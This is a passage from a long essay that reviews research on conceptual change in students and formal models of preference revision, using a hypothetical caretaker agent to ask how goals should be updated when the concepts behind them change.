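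The evidence suggests that students can correct an isolated belief quickly but change a concept with many uses gradually and unevenly. It's unclear whether they pass through coherent hybrids or rearrange fragments, and the answer may be different for concepts of the earth than for concepts of force.

### One decision or many?

The four accounts would give the caretaker different moments at which to reconsider its goal.

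If Posner and colleagues are right, the caretaker makes one main decision about its goal. It becomes dissatisfied with "moves by itself" as its definition of living, perhaps because a dry seed it had classed as lifeless sprouts, and then finds that "metabolises" explains more. When it replaces the old concept, it can compare the two and ask which one its goal should follow. However, plausibility and fruitfulness are reasons to use a concept for explanation, so "metabolises" may be far more fruitful in biology and still be a poor guide to what the caretaker cared about.

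Vosniadou's account implies that the caretaker makes a series of decisions, each using a concept it will later abandon. The theory-first caretaker, which accepted that the oak is alive and concluded that the oak must move unnoticed, already has a hybrid concept. The hybrid seems coherent to the caretaker, so nothing prompts it to treat its goal as unsettled. If it permanently rewrote the goal at this stage as "protect whatever moves, however slowly", the new goal would still exclude a seed that never moved.

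Chi's theory again suggests a single decision, but after some preparation. Take someone whose goal is to keep the heat in their house. If they think of heat as a substance, they should look for the holes it escapes through. Once they think of heating as a process, their goal also includes slowing the transfer of energy through walls and windows. They can anticipate this change because they must learn about processes before they can reclassify heat. The theory fits the caretaker only loosely, since oaks and dogs remain physical objects whatever the caretaker learns about metabolism.

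On diSessa's account, the caretaker may never face a moment of decision. In some situations movement makes it think of something as alive, and in others thirst does. In the earlier example, it chooses between rescuing a group of animals and machines and rescuing a group with fewer animals and several plants. In a flood it notices what is struggling to get away, so it counts animals and machines and prefers the first group. In a drought it notices what needs water, so it counts animals and plants and prefers the second. Each adjustment is small and easy to reverse, but together they may amount to a goal the caretaker would never have chosen, and it would have to compare its decisions across situations to notice.

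Because the process is gradual, it is also risky to treat the first successful revision as final. Children who have learned to group plants with animals face a further difficulty when they study photosynthesis. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues explain that thinking of living things as all alike makes it harder to understand that plants make their own food. A caretaker at the same stage would know that an oak is alive, but might try to feed it as they would a dog.

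All of this assumes that the goal changes when the concept does, which the teaching studies hardly test. The closest evidence comes from seven studies, found by Danielson and colleagues, that measured attitudes. The average effect was 0.08, not significantly different from zero. Seven studies are too few to show that attitudes don't change, but they don't support the assumption that a learner who corrects a belief will adjust its values to match without further effort.

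### Students have an answer key

The main limit of the analogy is that somebody already knows what the students should end up believing. Calling an idea a "misconception" assumes that the accepted answer is right, and writing a refutation text requires knowing which idea to refute. The effect sizes measure how much closer students get to the accepted answer.

The caretaker can find out whether oaks and robot vacuum cleaners metabolise, and the research on students applies fairly directly to questions like this, which have known answers. But biology can't settle whether the caretaker should go on protecting the vacuum cleaner. Calling its attachment to machines a misconception would assume that its goal was about metabolism all along.

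Unlike students, scientists who develop a new theory have no answer key, which makes them more like a learner revising a value concept. But scientists can test their theories against observations. No observation can refute "protect what moves" or "protect what metabolises", because these are goals and predict nothing. There may still be good reasons to prefer one, but they would have to come from elsewhere.

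The lack of an answer key for values also limits what we can infer about value revision from how students change. A child who believes the earth is hollow has teachers, globes and exams to push them towards the next model. Without that pressure, a learner revising its values could stop at a hybrid of old and new concepts that seemed coherent, and have no reason to suspect an error.

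## Do old concepts, and the attitudes tied to them, survive learning?

A student who gives the right answer may have lost the old idea, or may still have it and overrule it each time. An ordinary test can't distinguish these cases. But overruling an idea should take time, so psychologists look for surviving misconceptions by asking people to answer quickly and timing them.

### Answers under time pressure

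Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested whether intuitions survive learning science in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). According to Bonar's description of the study in *science fact or fiction*, 150 undergraduates judged 200 statements true or false as fast as they could. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "steel is denser than foam", and conflict on the rest. For example, ice seems denser than water but is less dense. In all ten areas of science the study covered, students were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted, whether they had learned the science in early childhood or late adolescence.

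Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, had already found much the same pattern in 65 students. On average, the students took 3.3 seconds to judge a statement when intuition and science agreed and 3.8 seconds when the two conflicted. For statements about physiology, such as "coral is alive" and "the sun is alive", conflict lowered accuracy from 94 per cent to 71 per cent.

The errors alone are weak evidence, because some students may never have learned the science. On the conflicting statements about evolution, they were right only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The delays are better evidence, because students were still significantly slower on the conflicting statements in nine of the ten areas when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. Even so, some of these statements may simply be harder, since most people think about fish more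 often than coral.

In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked undergraduates to decide quickly whether things were living. The students had more trouble with plants than with animals, and more trouble with nonliving things that move than with ones that stay still. University biology professors showed the same pattern, although the difference between plants and animals was smaller for them.

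Part of this could be due to the word "alive", which people often use only for animals in everyday speech. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) avoided the word by using statements such as "bacteria need nutrients" and "robots need nutrients". Students in the study were still about 120 milliseconds slower when intuition and science conflicted.

Midway through the session, these 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. The tutorial on life explained that living things are not simply the things that move by themselves, and gave algae and comets as counterexamples. Students' accuracy on conflicting statements in the subject they had just studied rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The extra time they needed for such statements fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell just as much in the subject they had not studied, so practice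 at the task explains this decrease.

The tutorial made students more accurate but not faster overall. If it had let them skip the old idea, they should have become faster too. Shtulman and Young think that both ideas still came to mind, and that the tutorial helped students choose between them. In a separate experiment with 100 students, they placed scientific diagrams between the statements as reminders, which also improved accuracy but not overall speed. But the tutorial lasted only seven minutes, and these experiments can't rule out that years of practice would remove the delay.

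The habit of checking a first response also seems to help. In *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, Young and Shtulman (2020) gave similar tutorials to 142 children aged 5 to 12. The children also answered brain teasers, such as what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. Regardless of age, children who avoided more tempting answers judged the scientific statements more accurately before the tutorial and gained more from it.

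### When knowledge of biology fades

People can return to treating movement as a sign of life even without time pressure. In *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*, Zaitchik and Solomon read people a list of 20 things and asked, without rushing them, whether each was alive.

| Share who said it was alive | Healthy young adults (20) | Healthy elderly adults (20) | Alzheimer's patients (24) |
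|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5% | 25% | 63% |
| Aeroplane | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Mountain | 5% | 0% | 21% |
| Table | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| At least one nonliving thing | 5% | 30% | 71% |

Every patient said that all four animals on the list were alive, and their mistakes were concentrated on things that move or do something, so they were not answering at random. But they didn't judge by movement alone, since none of them said that every active or moving object was alive.

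Shtulman and Young cite this result as evidence that people need inhibition, the ability to hold back a response, to suppress an old theory. They think the patients have lost some of that ability. Zaitchik and Solomon instead think that people have an innate tendency to see active things as agents, and that Alzheimer's disease damages knowledge of biology but spares this tendency. If so, the patients' childhood concept need not have stayed in memory for seventy years, because the tendency that produced it in childhood could be producing it again.

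If old concepts survive learning, moving things might still seem alive to the caretaker even after it deleted every trace of "alive means moving" from its memory.

### Twenty-five physicists in a scanner

Professional scientists are a harder test of whether old concepts survive learning, because they have had years to replace them. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) scanned the brains of 25 physicists, most of them university professors, while they judged 128 short statements. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is more active.

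The researchers matched the statements in pairs. For example, "A campfire contains thermal energy" and "An ice cube contains thermal energy" are both true, but someone who thinks that only hot things contain thermal energy would accept the first and reject the second. Half of the statements were about physics and half about biology, in which the physicists had only basic training. The physicists had up to ten seconds for each statement.

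| | Accuracy when naive and scientific ideas agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Mean time when they agree | Mean time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.3% | 80.6% | 3,542 ms | 4,181 ms |
| Biology | 89.6% | 76.4% | 3,182 ms | 3,455 ms |

The physicists got almost one in five of the physics statements wrong when the ideas conflicted, although the sentences were simple enough for a 12-year-old to read. Conflict also made them take 18 per cent longer in physics but only 9 per cent longer in biology. The researchers did not match the physics and biology statements for length, so this difference does not show that expertise makes the conflict worse.

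Several frontal regions were more active for the conflicting physics statements, including the left inferior frontal gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus on both sides. Earlier research links both areas to holding back a habitual response. A region at the back left of the brain was also more active. Only one region, at the back right, was more active when the ideas agreed.

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues had predicted that the conflicting statements would also activate a third frontal region, the anterior cingulate cortex, which is associated with detecting errors and conflict. Its activity increased in biology but not in physics. The researchers suggest that the physicists were more certain of their physics answers. This is plausible, but they didn't analyse certainty and reached this explanation after seeing the result.

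### Inhibition, switching or plain difficulty?

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues conclude that even experts probably have to inhibit naive ideas. The behavioural results support part of this claim, since something about the naive idea appears to make the physicists slower and less accurate. The inference from frontal activity to inhibition is weaker.

Researchers call this kind of step a reverse inference, because it goes from brain activity back to a mental process. Activity in the middle frontal gyrus is some evidence of inhibition, but the region is also active in working memory and in switching between tasks. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considerable caution. They also argue that comparing matched statements makes the inference more reliable, because it removes activity that both kinds of statement share, such as activity from reading.

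Matching doesn't rule out all other explanations. The physicists took longer and made more errors on the conflicting statements, so they may have been rereading them, or weighing what "contains" means, without suppressing anything. The analysis compared blocks of four statements, so it did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers also used a lenient statistical threshold. They warn that it tends to produce large clusters of activity, and that nobody can be confident which regions within a cluster are responding.

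*The roles of switching and inhibition in adult counterintuitive scientific thinking* raises the possibility that people switch between the old idea and the new one instead of merely inhibiting the old one. Switching also takes time, and it fits the observation in the last section that physicists talk about heat as a substance when convenient. A bilingual person might hesitate similarly over a word that means different things in their two languages, even though neither meaning is wrong.

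A simpler explanation is that the scientific answer is less well practised and takes longer to recall. This fits the slow answers, but it doesn't explain as easily why people make the errors the old idea predicts, such as judging moving things to be alive. The case that old ideas survive in some form is therefore much stronger than the case that people deal with them by inhibiting them.

### Which idea prevails?

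The education researcher Patrice Potvin has built these findings into an account of learning he calls conceptual prevalence. On this account, several conceptions of the same thing coexist and compete, and learning changes which one prevails. Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023) use three terms for this competition in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*.

- Adherence is how useful a conception seems to a person in a particular context, compared with its rivals.
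- Prevalence is the position of the conception with the highest adherence in that context. It is usually the only one the person is aware of.
- Interference is the distracting effect of the others, which researchers measure as a delay in giving the right answer.

Someone who finds both "all living things are mobile" and "all living things reproduce" credible may hesitate when asked whether trees are living things.

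Potvin and colleagues tested 953 people, from primary school pupils to university physics teachers. Each person saw pairs of objects, such as a metal ball and a wooden ball of the same size, and predicted which would land first if someone dropped both from a tall building. On Earth, the metal ball lands first because air resistance slows the wooden one more. Sometimes the building was on the Moon, where there is no air and both balls land together.

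The belief that heavier objects always land first became less common with training, but the mistaken belief that all objects land together, even in air, became more common. This second mistake was most common among secondary school and college science teachers. People with more training did better on the Moon problems but worse on the Earth ones, because they had learned Galileo's principle so well that they applied it even where air resistance matters.

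In the most experienced groups, this new mistake delayed correct answers by up to half a second. The old idea that heavier things fall first caused no delay on average, except in the youngest group. This counts against the view that childhood misconceptions interfere for life, although Potvin and colleagues suspect that their task hid the effect, because the old idea gives the right answer to many of the easier problems.

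The study tested each person only once, so the differences between groups may partly reflect who chose to take part. It also included only nine university physics teachers, who seemed less attached to the new mistake than those in schools and colleges. Still, on Earth the childish idea was often a better guide than the lesson meant to correct it, so anyone who had completely replaced the idea with the lesson would have lost something useful.

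Likewise, a caretaker searching a collapsed building for survivors should look and listen for movement, even if it no longer thinks that movement is what makes something alive.

### Do attitudes follow when concepts change?

All of these experiments measure how people classify things or predict what those things will do. A value concept also carries an attitude, which might change with the concept, change later or stay the same. The seven studies of refutation texts discussed in the last section showed almost no average effect on attitudes, but the results of individual experiments are more mixed.

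In *Modifying Knowledge, Emotions, and Attitudes Regarding Genetically Modified Foods* (2017), Heddy, Danielson and colleagues measured students' knowledge of genetically modified food and their attitudes towards it. Students who read a refutation text on the subject corrected more of their misconceptions than a comparison group did. Those whose understanding changed more also tended to become more favourable towards the food, as we would expect if their misconceptions had caused their dislike.

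People can stop believing a myth about a vaccine without becoming more willing to take it. In *Does correcting myths about the flu vaccine work?* (2015), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave Americans information refuting the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu. Fewer people believed the myth afterwards, but those most worried about side effects became less willing to be vaccinated. Kathryn Haglin repeated the experiment in *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) and did not find this drop in willingness. The original result may therefore have been due to chance, and it is a poor basis for saying that corrections backfire.

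Surveys find a closer connection between knowledge and attitudes. In the summer of 2020, Labotka and Gelman (2022), in *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, questioned 238 American adults, half about COVID-19 and half about the common cold. Old and new ideas coexisted here too, since roughly 40 per cent of those who attributed illness to viral transmission also endorsed a folk theory, such as that cold weather makes people ill. In the COVID-19 group, people with more accurate knowledge were more willing to be vaccinated and took more precautions. But they also trusted medical scientists more, which could explain both their knowledge and their willingness. The survey did not change anyone's concepts, so it can't show whether doing so would have changed their attitudes.

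These attitudes are mostly about means to an end. People want to stay healthy, and they judge a vaccine or a food by whether they believe it will help. Correcting that belief should change what they do unless something else, such as distrust or a general dislike of injections, also supports the old attitude. The caretaker may value moving things for their own sake, so these results may not apply to the caretaker.

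### Standards that move by themselves

People can also change how they apply a value concept when nobody has taught them anything. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purplish dots blue, even when the researchers had warned them about the change or offered them money to be consistent.

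The researchers then asked people to judge proposals for scientific studies that ranged from clearly ethical to clearly unethical. As the clearly unethical ones became rarer, people started to reject more of the ambiguous ones. In *Human ageing is associated with more rigid concept spaces*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues later found that older adults shifted less than younger ones in judgements of both colour and ethics.

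These participants may have kept the same meaning of "unethical" but judged each proposal against the ones they had seen recently, as a cool room feels warm to someone who has just come in from the snow. Whether the shift is a mistake depends on the task. A lifeguard on a quiet beach can sensibly pay attention to swimmers who would not have seemed urgent on a busy one, but a technician testing water for lead should not lower the limit just because contaminated samples have become rare.

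The caretaker could go wrong in the same way without revising anything. If it rescues nearly every animal in serious danger, it may start to treat mild discomfort as danger, and believe its goal is unchanged because the wording is the same.

### What the caretaker does in a hurry

Suppose the caretaker has decided after careful thought that animals and plants count and machines do not. In the flood, it should save the two animals and six plants rather than the four animals and three machines. But with only seconds to choose, it may save the animals and machines because they are moving. None of these experiments timed people while they chose what to protect, so this is an extrapolation from how people classify things. The extrapolation is fairly small, though, because the caretaker has to classify things before it can protect them.

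If the caretaker were like the students after their tutorial, it would still classify most things correctly, but its errors would tend to count against plants and in favour of machines. Over many emergencies, these errors would add up to a policy it had rejected.

The caretaker can reduce this risk by deciding before the flood which things to save, so that it has less to classify during the flood. Reminders may also help, since both the tutorial and the scientific diagrams improved students' accuracy. The caretaker should test its new concept on quick decisions as well as slow ones, because slow decisions alone would not reveal the problem.

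The caretaker may still feel reluctant to let the robot vacuum cleaner sink. If the reluctance comes from quickly misclassifying the machine as alive, it should fade once the caretaker has had time to remember that the machine isn't. If the reluctance persists, the caretaker cares about the machine for a reason that doesn't depend on thinking it alive, so correcting the caretaker's beliefs about life won't remove the attachment.

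## Should preferences be revised directly or only through beliefs?

On the standard view of rational choice, an agent's fundamental preferences are fixed, and new information changes only how it pursues them. Dietrich and List (2011) describe and reject this view in *A model of non-informational preference change*. If the view is right, a learner should revise its beliefs and leave its fundamental preferences alone. The alternative is to revise preferences directly, using rules like those for beliefs.

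### Old fish

Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* gives an example that fits the standard view. A diner wants to eat some sushi, learns that the cook used old fish, and now wants not to eat it. The diner still ranks the four complete states (eating or not eating, with fresh or old fish) as before.

| | The fish is fresh | The fish is old |
|---|---|---|
| **Eat** | Best | Worst |
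| **Don't eat** | Middle | Middle |

At first the diner expected eating to lead to the best state, and now expects it to lead to the worst.

Lang and van der Torre's model orders a set of possible worlds in two ways, by plausibility and by preference. To decide whether they want to eat, a diner finds the most plausible worlds in which they eat and the most plausible worlds in which they don't, then compares the two groups by preference. New information changes only the plausibility ordering. Decision theorists describe the same process with numbers. New information can lower the expected utility of eating by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, while the utilities of those outcomes stay the same.

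Lang and van der Torre list several postulates for preferences that change in this way. The simplest is that a learner who wants α to be true, and then learns that it is true, should still want it:

*P*α → [∗α]*P*α

*P*α means that the learner prefers α to ¬α, and [∗α] means "after revising by α". The postulate holds under two conditions. First, learning α must not change the plausibility order among the α-worlds or among the ¬α-worlds, as Darwiche and Pearl's first two postulates require. Second, the learner must compare the most plausible α-worlds with the most plausible ¬α-worlds, even if one kind has become implausible. If it looked only at the most plausible worlds overall, it would find no ¬α-worlds to compare after learning α.

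A job example illustrates their abstract counterexample for the first condition. Someone would most like to be rich and unemployed, but wants a job because they expect to be poor without one. They get the job. Suppose their revision rule now treats all jobless worlds as equally plausible, including the one in which they win the lottery. If they judge each group of worlds by its best member, they will now prefer to be unemployed.

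### Does the language have a word for freshness?

Lang and van der Torre remark that whether the diner's preferences changed depends on how finely the language distinguishes states of the world. If the language has terms for both eating and freshness, the diner's ranking of states stays the same. If it has a term only for eating, there are two states, "eat" and "don't eat", and the diner's ranking of them has reversed.

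A modeller can therefore often turn a change of preference into a change of belief by describing the states in more detail. In another of their examples, Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality until she wins ten million dollars. If the states include her wealth, her preferences over states may never have changed. This is harder to say about someone who simply grows tired of their favourite mustard, unless the states also describe that person's tastes.

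Adding detail is reasonable in the sushi case because the diner already knew about old fish and would have refused it if asked. The caretaker could not have answered a similar question about oaks and stones, because its old language grouped them together as things that don't move by themselves. Anyone who claims that the caretaker's preferences were fixed all along must explain how it ranked oaks against stones before it had separate classes for them.

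The caretaker's past behaviour doesn't settle whether it should value what moves or what is alive, because it never had to choose between them. Unlike the diner, whose fixed ranking determines what to do about old fish, the caretaker has no such ranking, so a modeller who supplies one makes the decision for it.

Dietrich and List's theory allows preferences to change without new information, because the properties that motivate a person can change. The person's weighing of every combination of properties stays fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* gives the example of a student choosing a course. Medicine has a great professor, physics involves a lot of mathematics, and biology has neither. If the professor stops mattering to the student and the mathematics starts to matter, the student's preference can switch from medicine to physics.

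Strohmaier and Messerli object that the weighing is itself much like a preference, and that the theory does not explain how the weighing could change. Under the theory, a student whose weighing counts mathematics as a drawback can never come to love it. The caretaker's weighing would also have to include metabolism before the caretaker had the concept.

### Revising the preferences themselves

Sven Ove Hansson adapted AGM to preferences and distinguished four operations.

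| Operation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The learner accepts a new preference | A diner comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan food |
| Contraction | The learner gives up a preference | The diner no longer prefers Afghan food to Chinese food |
| Addition | A new alternative becomes available | A Danish restaurant opens |
| Subtraction | An alternative disappears | The Bangladeshi restaurant closes |

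Hansson represents a learner's preferences as a set of rankings, and the learner holds a preference only if every ranking in the set agrees on it. This allows for some kinds of indecision. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a reader who remembers preferring either *The Dispossessed* or *The Lord of the Rings* to *Death on the Nile*, but not which. One ranking puts the first book above *Death on the Nile*, and another puts the second book above it. The reader then holds the either-or preference but neither of the two specific preferences.

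To revise, the learner chooses the new ranking most similar to the old one. Hansson treats each ranking as a list of pairs, in which ⟨*A*, *B*⟩ means that *A* is at least as good as *B*, and counts the pairs that appear in only one of the two lists. The learner can also mark certain alternatives as loosened, which gives priority to keeping its preferences among the others. It then changes those preferences as little as possible and uses the total count only to break ties.

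### Three restaurants

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, tests this measure on a simple case. A diner prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After sampling both menus, the diner comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Keeping both original preferences would rank the Afghan restaurant above the Chinese one, so the diner must give up at least one of them. Three strict rankings of the restaurants fit the new preference.

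| New order | Old comparisons reversed | Original preference that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 | Bangladeshi over Chinese |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 | Afghan over Bangladeshi |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 | Neither |

Each reversal removes one pair and adds another, so Hansson's distances for the three orders are 4, 4 and 6. Minimal change excludes the third order, but the first two tie.

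Priorities can break the tie. If the Chinese food was better than the diner expected, it makes sense to loosen the Chinese restaurant's place in the ranking and keep the order of the other two, which gives Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If the Afghan food was a disappointment, the diner should loosen the Afghan restaurant's place instead, which gives Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. But the diner has to know why their preference changed, and "I now prefer Chinese to Afghan" doesn't include the reason.

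### Preferences about preferences

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, break ties by ranking the comparisons themselves, much as an entrenchment ordering ranks beliefs. They consider only direct comparisons, those between neighbours in the old order.

1. It accepts the new preference and keeps everything that is not part of a conflict with it.
2. It takes the highest-ranked of the direct comparisons in conflict and adds them back, unless this would create a cycle.
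3. It does the same with each lower rank in turn.

If the diner ranks "Afghan over Bangladeshi" above "Bangladeshi over Chinese", the new order is Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If the two comparisons rank equally, the diner drops both and has no view on how the Bangladeshi restaurant compares with the others. This resembles the caretaker suspending judgement about whether the oak moves, but it removes less than full meet contraction because the learner keeps every preference outside the conflict.

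Haret and Wallner prove that this procedure is equivalent to four postulates. The first allows the learner to build its new ranking only from the new preference and old direct comparisons. The second makes it keep whatever is not in dispute. The other two correspond to AGM's supplementary postulates and make its choices consistent across revisions. A learner that satisfies all four behaves as if it had a ranking of its own preferences. If that ranking has no ties, the learner never has to drop two competing comparisons together. As with entrenchment, the theorem does not determine the ranking, and Haret and Wallner say they aim only to make the learner's choices coherent.

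The result also needs a restriction that has no counterpart in AGM. Suppose the diner's old order is Afghan, Bangladeshi, Chinese, Danish, and they care least about the comparison "Chinese over Danish". If they come to prefer Danish to Afghan, they drop that comparison and keep the other two. If they also come to prefer Chinese to Afghan, they can no longer keep both "Afghan over Bangladeshi" and "Bangladeshi over Chinese". They drop "Bangladeshi over Chinese", which lets them keep "Chinese over Danish" even though they care about it less. Haret and Wallner apply their last two postulates only to pairs of new preferences that do not interfere with each other in this way.

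### Counting what has to go

With more alternatives, changing one preference can require changing many others. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, describe Alice, who ranks fruit in the order apple, pear, orange, banana. She hears that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer bananas. She must then give up "apple over banana" and at least one preference in every chain that implies it.

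Suppose Alice ranks apples above bananas, with pears and oranges in between, and then reverses her preference between apples and bananas. Alechina and colleagues prove that the smallest number of preferences she can remove is one more than the number of alternatives ranked between the two, which is three here. She can remove three preferences in three ways, and each gives a different order once she adds "banana over apple".

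| Preferences removed besides "apple over banana" | New order |
|---|---|
| Pear over banana, orange over banana | Banana, apple, pear, orange |
| Apple over pear, apple over orange | Pear, orange, banana, apple |
| Apple over pear, orange over banana | Pear, banana, apple, orange |

They also give an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of alternatives. It always chooses the first option in the table, so whatever the learner has come to like better rises above its old rival. This fits Alice's case because she heard good news about bananas, but it would fit less well if she had heard bad news about apples. Both options are minimal under the theorem, so an algorithm that returns only one answer needs some way to choose between them.

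Removing several preferences at once is much harder. Suppose the original diner, with three restaurants, wants to stop preferring Afghan to Chinese and Afghan to Bangladeshi. To remove the first preference, the algorithm also removes "Bangladeshi over Chinese". It then removes the second, leaving the diner with no preferences. If the diner had considered both together, they could have kept "Bangladeshi over Chinese". Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of removals is NP-hard in general, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They have a fast method for cases in which the removals don't interact. A learner whose ontology changes may have to reconsider hundreds of preferences together, and it might not be able to find the smallest revision.

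### Bradley's rule

The philosopher Richard Bradley uses degrees of desirability instead of rankings. His *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008) compares a model in which only information changes, a second in which prior beliefs can change too, and a third in which fundamental desires can change as well.

The third model divides the possibilities into a partition, a set of cases *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, of which exactly one is true. The learner decides how desirable each case now is, and the rule works out what this means for everything else. If its beliefs stay the same, the new desirability of any prospect *X* is

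*v*\*(*X*) = *v*(*X*) + Σ [*v*\*(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ)] × *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*)

Here *v* is the old desirability, *v*\* is the new one, and *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*) is the probability of case *A*ᵢ if *X* happens. To get the new desirability of *X*, the learner multiplies the change in each case's desirability by that case's probability given *X*, then adds the results to the old desirability of *X*.

Suppose the caretaker can save a sealed crate, which has an 80 per cent chance of holding a plant and a 20 per cent chance of holding a machine. Under the caretaker's old values, saving a plant is worth 0 and saving a machine is worth 1, so saving the crate is worth 0.2. The caretaker then decides that saving a plant is worth 1 and saving a machine is worth 0. The value of saving the crate changes by (1 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.2) = 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

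The rule assumes that preferences within each case stay the same. For example, if the caretaker prefers a gentle rescue to a rough one supposing the crate holds a plant, it must still prefer the gentle rescue under that supposition after the change.

The full version of the rule also allows probabilities to change, so it covers the sushi example. Suppose eating fresh sushi is worth 10, eating old sushi is worth −10, and not eating is worth 0. If the probability that the fish is old rises from 5 to 95 per cent, the desirability of eating falls from 9 to −9, although the diner's tastes have not changed.

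### Grüne-Yanoff's criticisms

Bradley's rule doesn't help with the three restaurants. The natural partition consists of the restaurants themselves, so the diner must supply a new desirability for each before using the rule, and the formula then reduces to *v*\*(*X*) = *v*\*(*X*) for each restaurant *X*.

Grüne-Yanoff considers Bradley's rule unrealistic. His favourite lunch spot has 23 items on its menu, and when he changes his mind about two of them, he wants to know how that should affect his preferences over the rest. But the rule requires him to have re-rated the whole menu already. It also has no measure of similarity, so it gives no reason to prefer any one of the three restaurant orders over the others.

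Grüne-Yanoff tries adding such a measure in two ways. The first counts how many restaurants get a new rating. It excludes the third order, as Hansson's measure does, but with four restaurants it treats moving the favourite to last place as a single small change, although this reverses three comparisons. The second adds up the sizes of the rating changes. It makes all three orders in the original example equally close to the old one, which he regards as wrong.

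Desirabilities also can't represent a comparison that someone has never made. Suppose two diners prefer Afghan restaurants to Bangladeshi ones and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but only one has compared Afghan with Chinese. Both come to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and then Bangladeshi to Afghan. The diner who never made the comparison can accept both changes. The other also prefers Afghan to Chinese, and must give up either that preference or the new one for Chinese over Bangladeshi. Bradley's numbers place every restaurant on one scale, so they represent the two diners identically.

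### In defence of the Bayesian rule

Much of the ambiguity arises because we know so little about the diner. Suppose the original ratings were 3 for Afghan, 2 for Bangladeshi and 1 for Chinese. The Afghan rating could have fallen to just below 1, the Chinese rating could have risen to just above 3, or both could have moved just past 2 in opposite directions, which gives the third order. Each possibility changes the ratings by slightly more than two points in total.

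The third order is not obviously the more drastic one, because the diner sampled both menus and could easily have been pleased by one and disappointed by the other without changing their opinion of the Bangladeshi restaurant. Counting reversed comparisons makes this look like giving up every old preference. A diner who re-rates each restaurant after tasting the food does not need to break a tie.

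Grüne-Yanoff partly anticipates this reply. He excludes the third order only if the diner has no particular reason for it. One such reason might be that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have Pakistani chefs, so a diner who comes to prefer Chinese food to one has a reason to prefer it to the other. He concedes that Hansson's model can't easily represent a rule such as "if this preference changes, that one must too", has trouble with preferences for things as means to an end, and leaves out useful information about degrees of belief and desire.

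Another defence is that Bradley never meant the rule to produce the initial change of taste. *The kinematics of belief and desire* treats preference change as a matter of judgement, not a mechanical result of fixed desires and new information. The rule applies only after the learner has made that judgement. This answers the complaint that the rule doesn't settle the restaurant case, but it also shows how little the rule restricts a learner. Bradley proved that any change in beliefs and desires fits the rule for some choice of partition, so the rule excludes nothing until the learner has chosen one. Strohmaier and Messerli think the two approaches suit different purposes, and that preference logic is better when a modeller wants to assume as little as possible.

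### Giving the caretaker a new preference

The caretaker should revise only its beliefs when its old preferences already cover what it has learned. If it discovers that a motionless beetle was merely resting, it should protect the beetle but need not change its ranking of states. Learning about metabolism is different, because the caretaker's old ranking didn't distinguish the new kinds of things.

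Direct revision can handle such a change only if someone supplies a new preference to start from. Suppose the caretaker has valued dogs and vacuum cleaners equally, and both above oaks. It then accepts that an oak matters more than a vacuum cleaner. Five complete rankings are consistent with this new preference. The right-hand column gives each ranking's distance from the old one, by Hansson's measure.

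| New ranking | Distance |
|---|---|
| Dog above oak, oak above vacuum cleaner | 3 |
| Dog and oak equal, both above vacuum cleaner | 4 |
| Oak above dog and vacuum cleaner, which are equal | 4 |
| Oak above dog, dog above vacuum cleaner | 5 |
| Oak above vacuum cleaner, vacuum cleaner above dog | 5 |

Minimal change selects the first ranking, in which dogs matter more than oaks. But if "alive" means "metabolises", dogs and oaks should count equally, as they do in the second ranking. Setting priorities for which items can move doesn't produce the second ranking either. If the caretaker lets only the oak move, because the lesson was about plants, it keeps dogs and vacuum cleaners tied and ends up valuing oaks above both.

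If the caretaker instead starts by accepting that an oak matters as much as a dog, and again loosens only the oak, it values all three equally. It now protects plants and still protects machines.

All of these methods also assume that the learner has already accepted the new preference. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that if two medical students who prefer medicine to physics both see a patient die, only one might switch to physics. They explain the difference by how committed each student is to the preference, meaning how intense an experience it would take to change it. A strongly committed caretaker might therefore hear the biology lesson and still rank vacuum cleaners above oaks. Whether it would be stubborn or faithful to its goal in doing so depends on what that goal was originally about.

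## What was the old goal about: its examples, its definition or its role?

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about scientific words. Physicists kept the word "mass" when they changed their theory of it, for instance, but it isn't obvious that they still meant the same quantity. The three main answers are that an old word referred to whatever met its definition, whatever kind its examples belonged to, or whatever filled its role in the old theory.

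### Definitions, examples and roles

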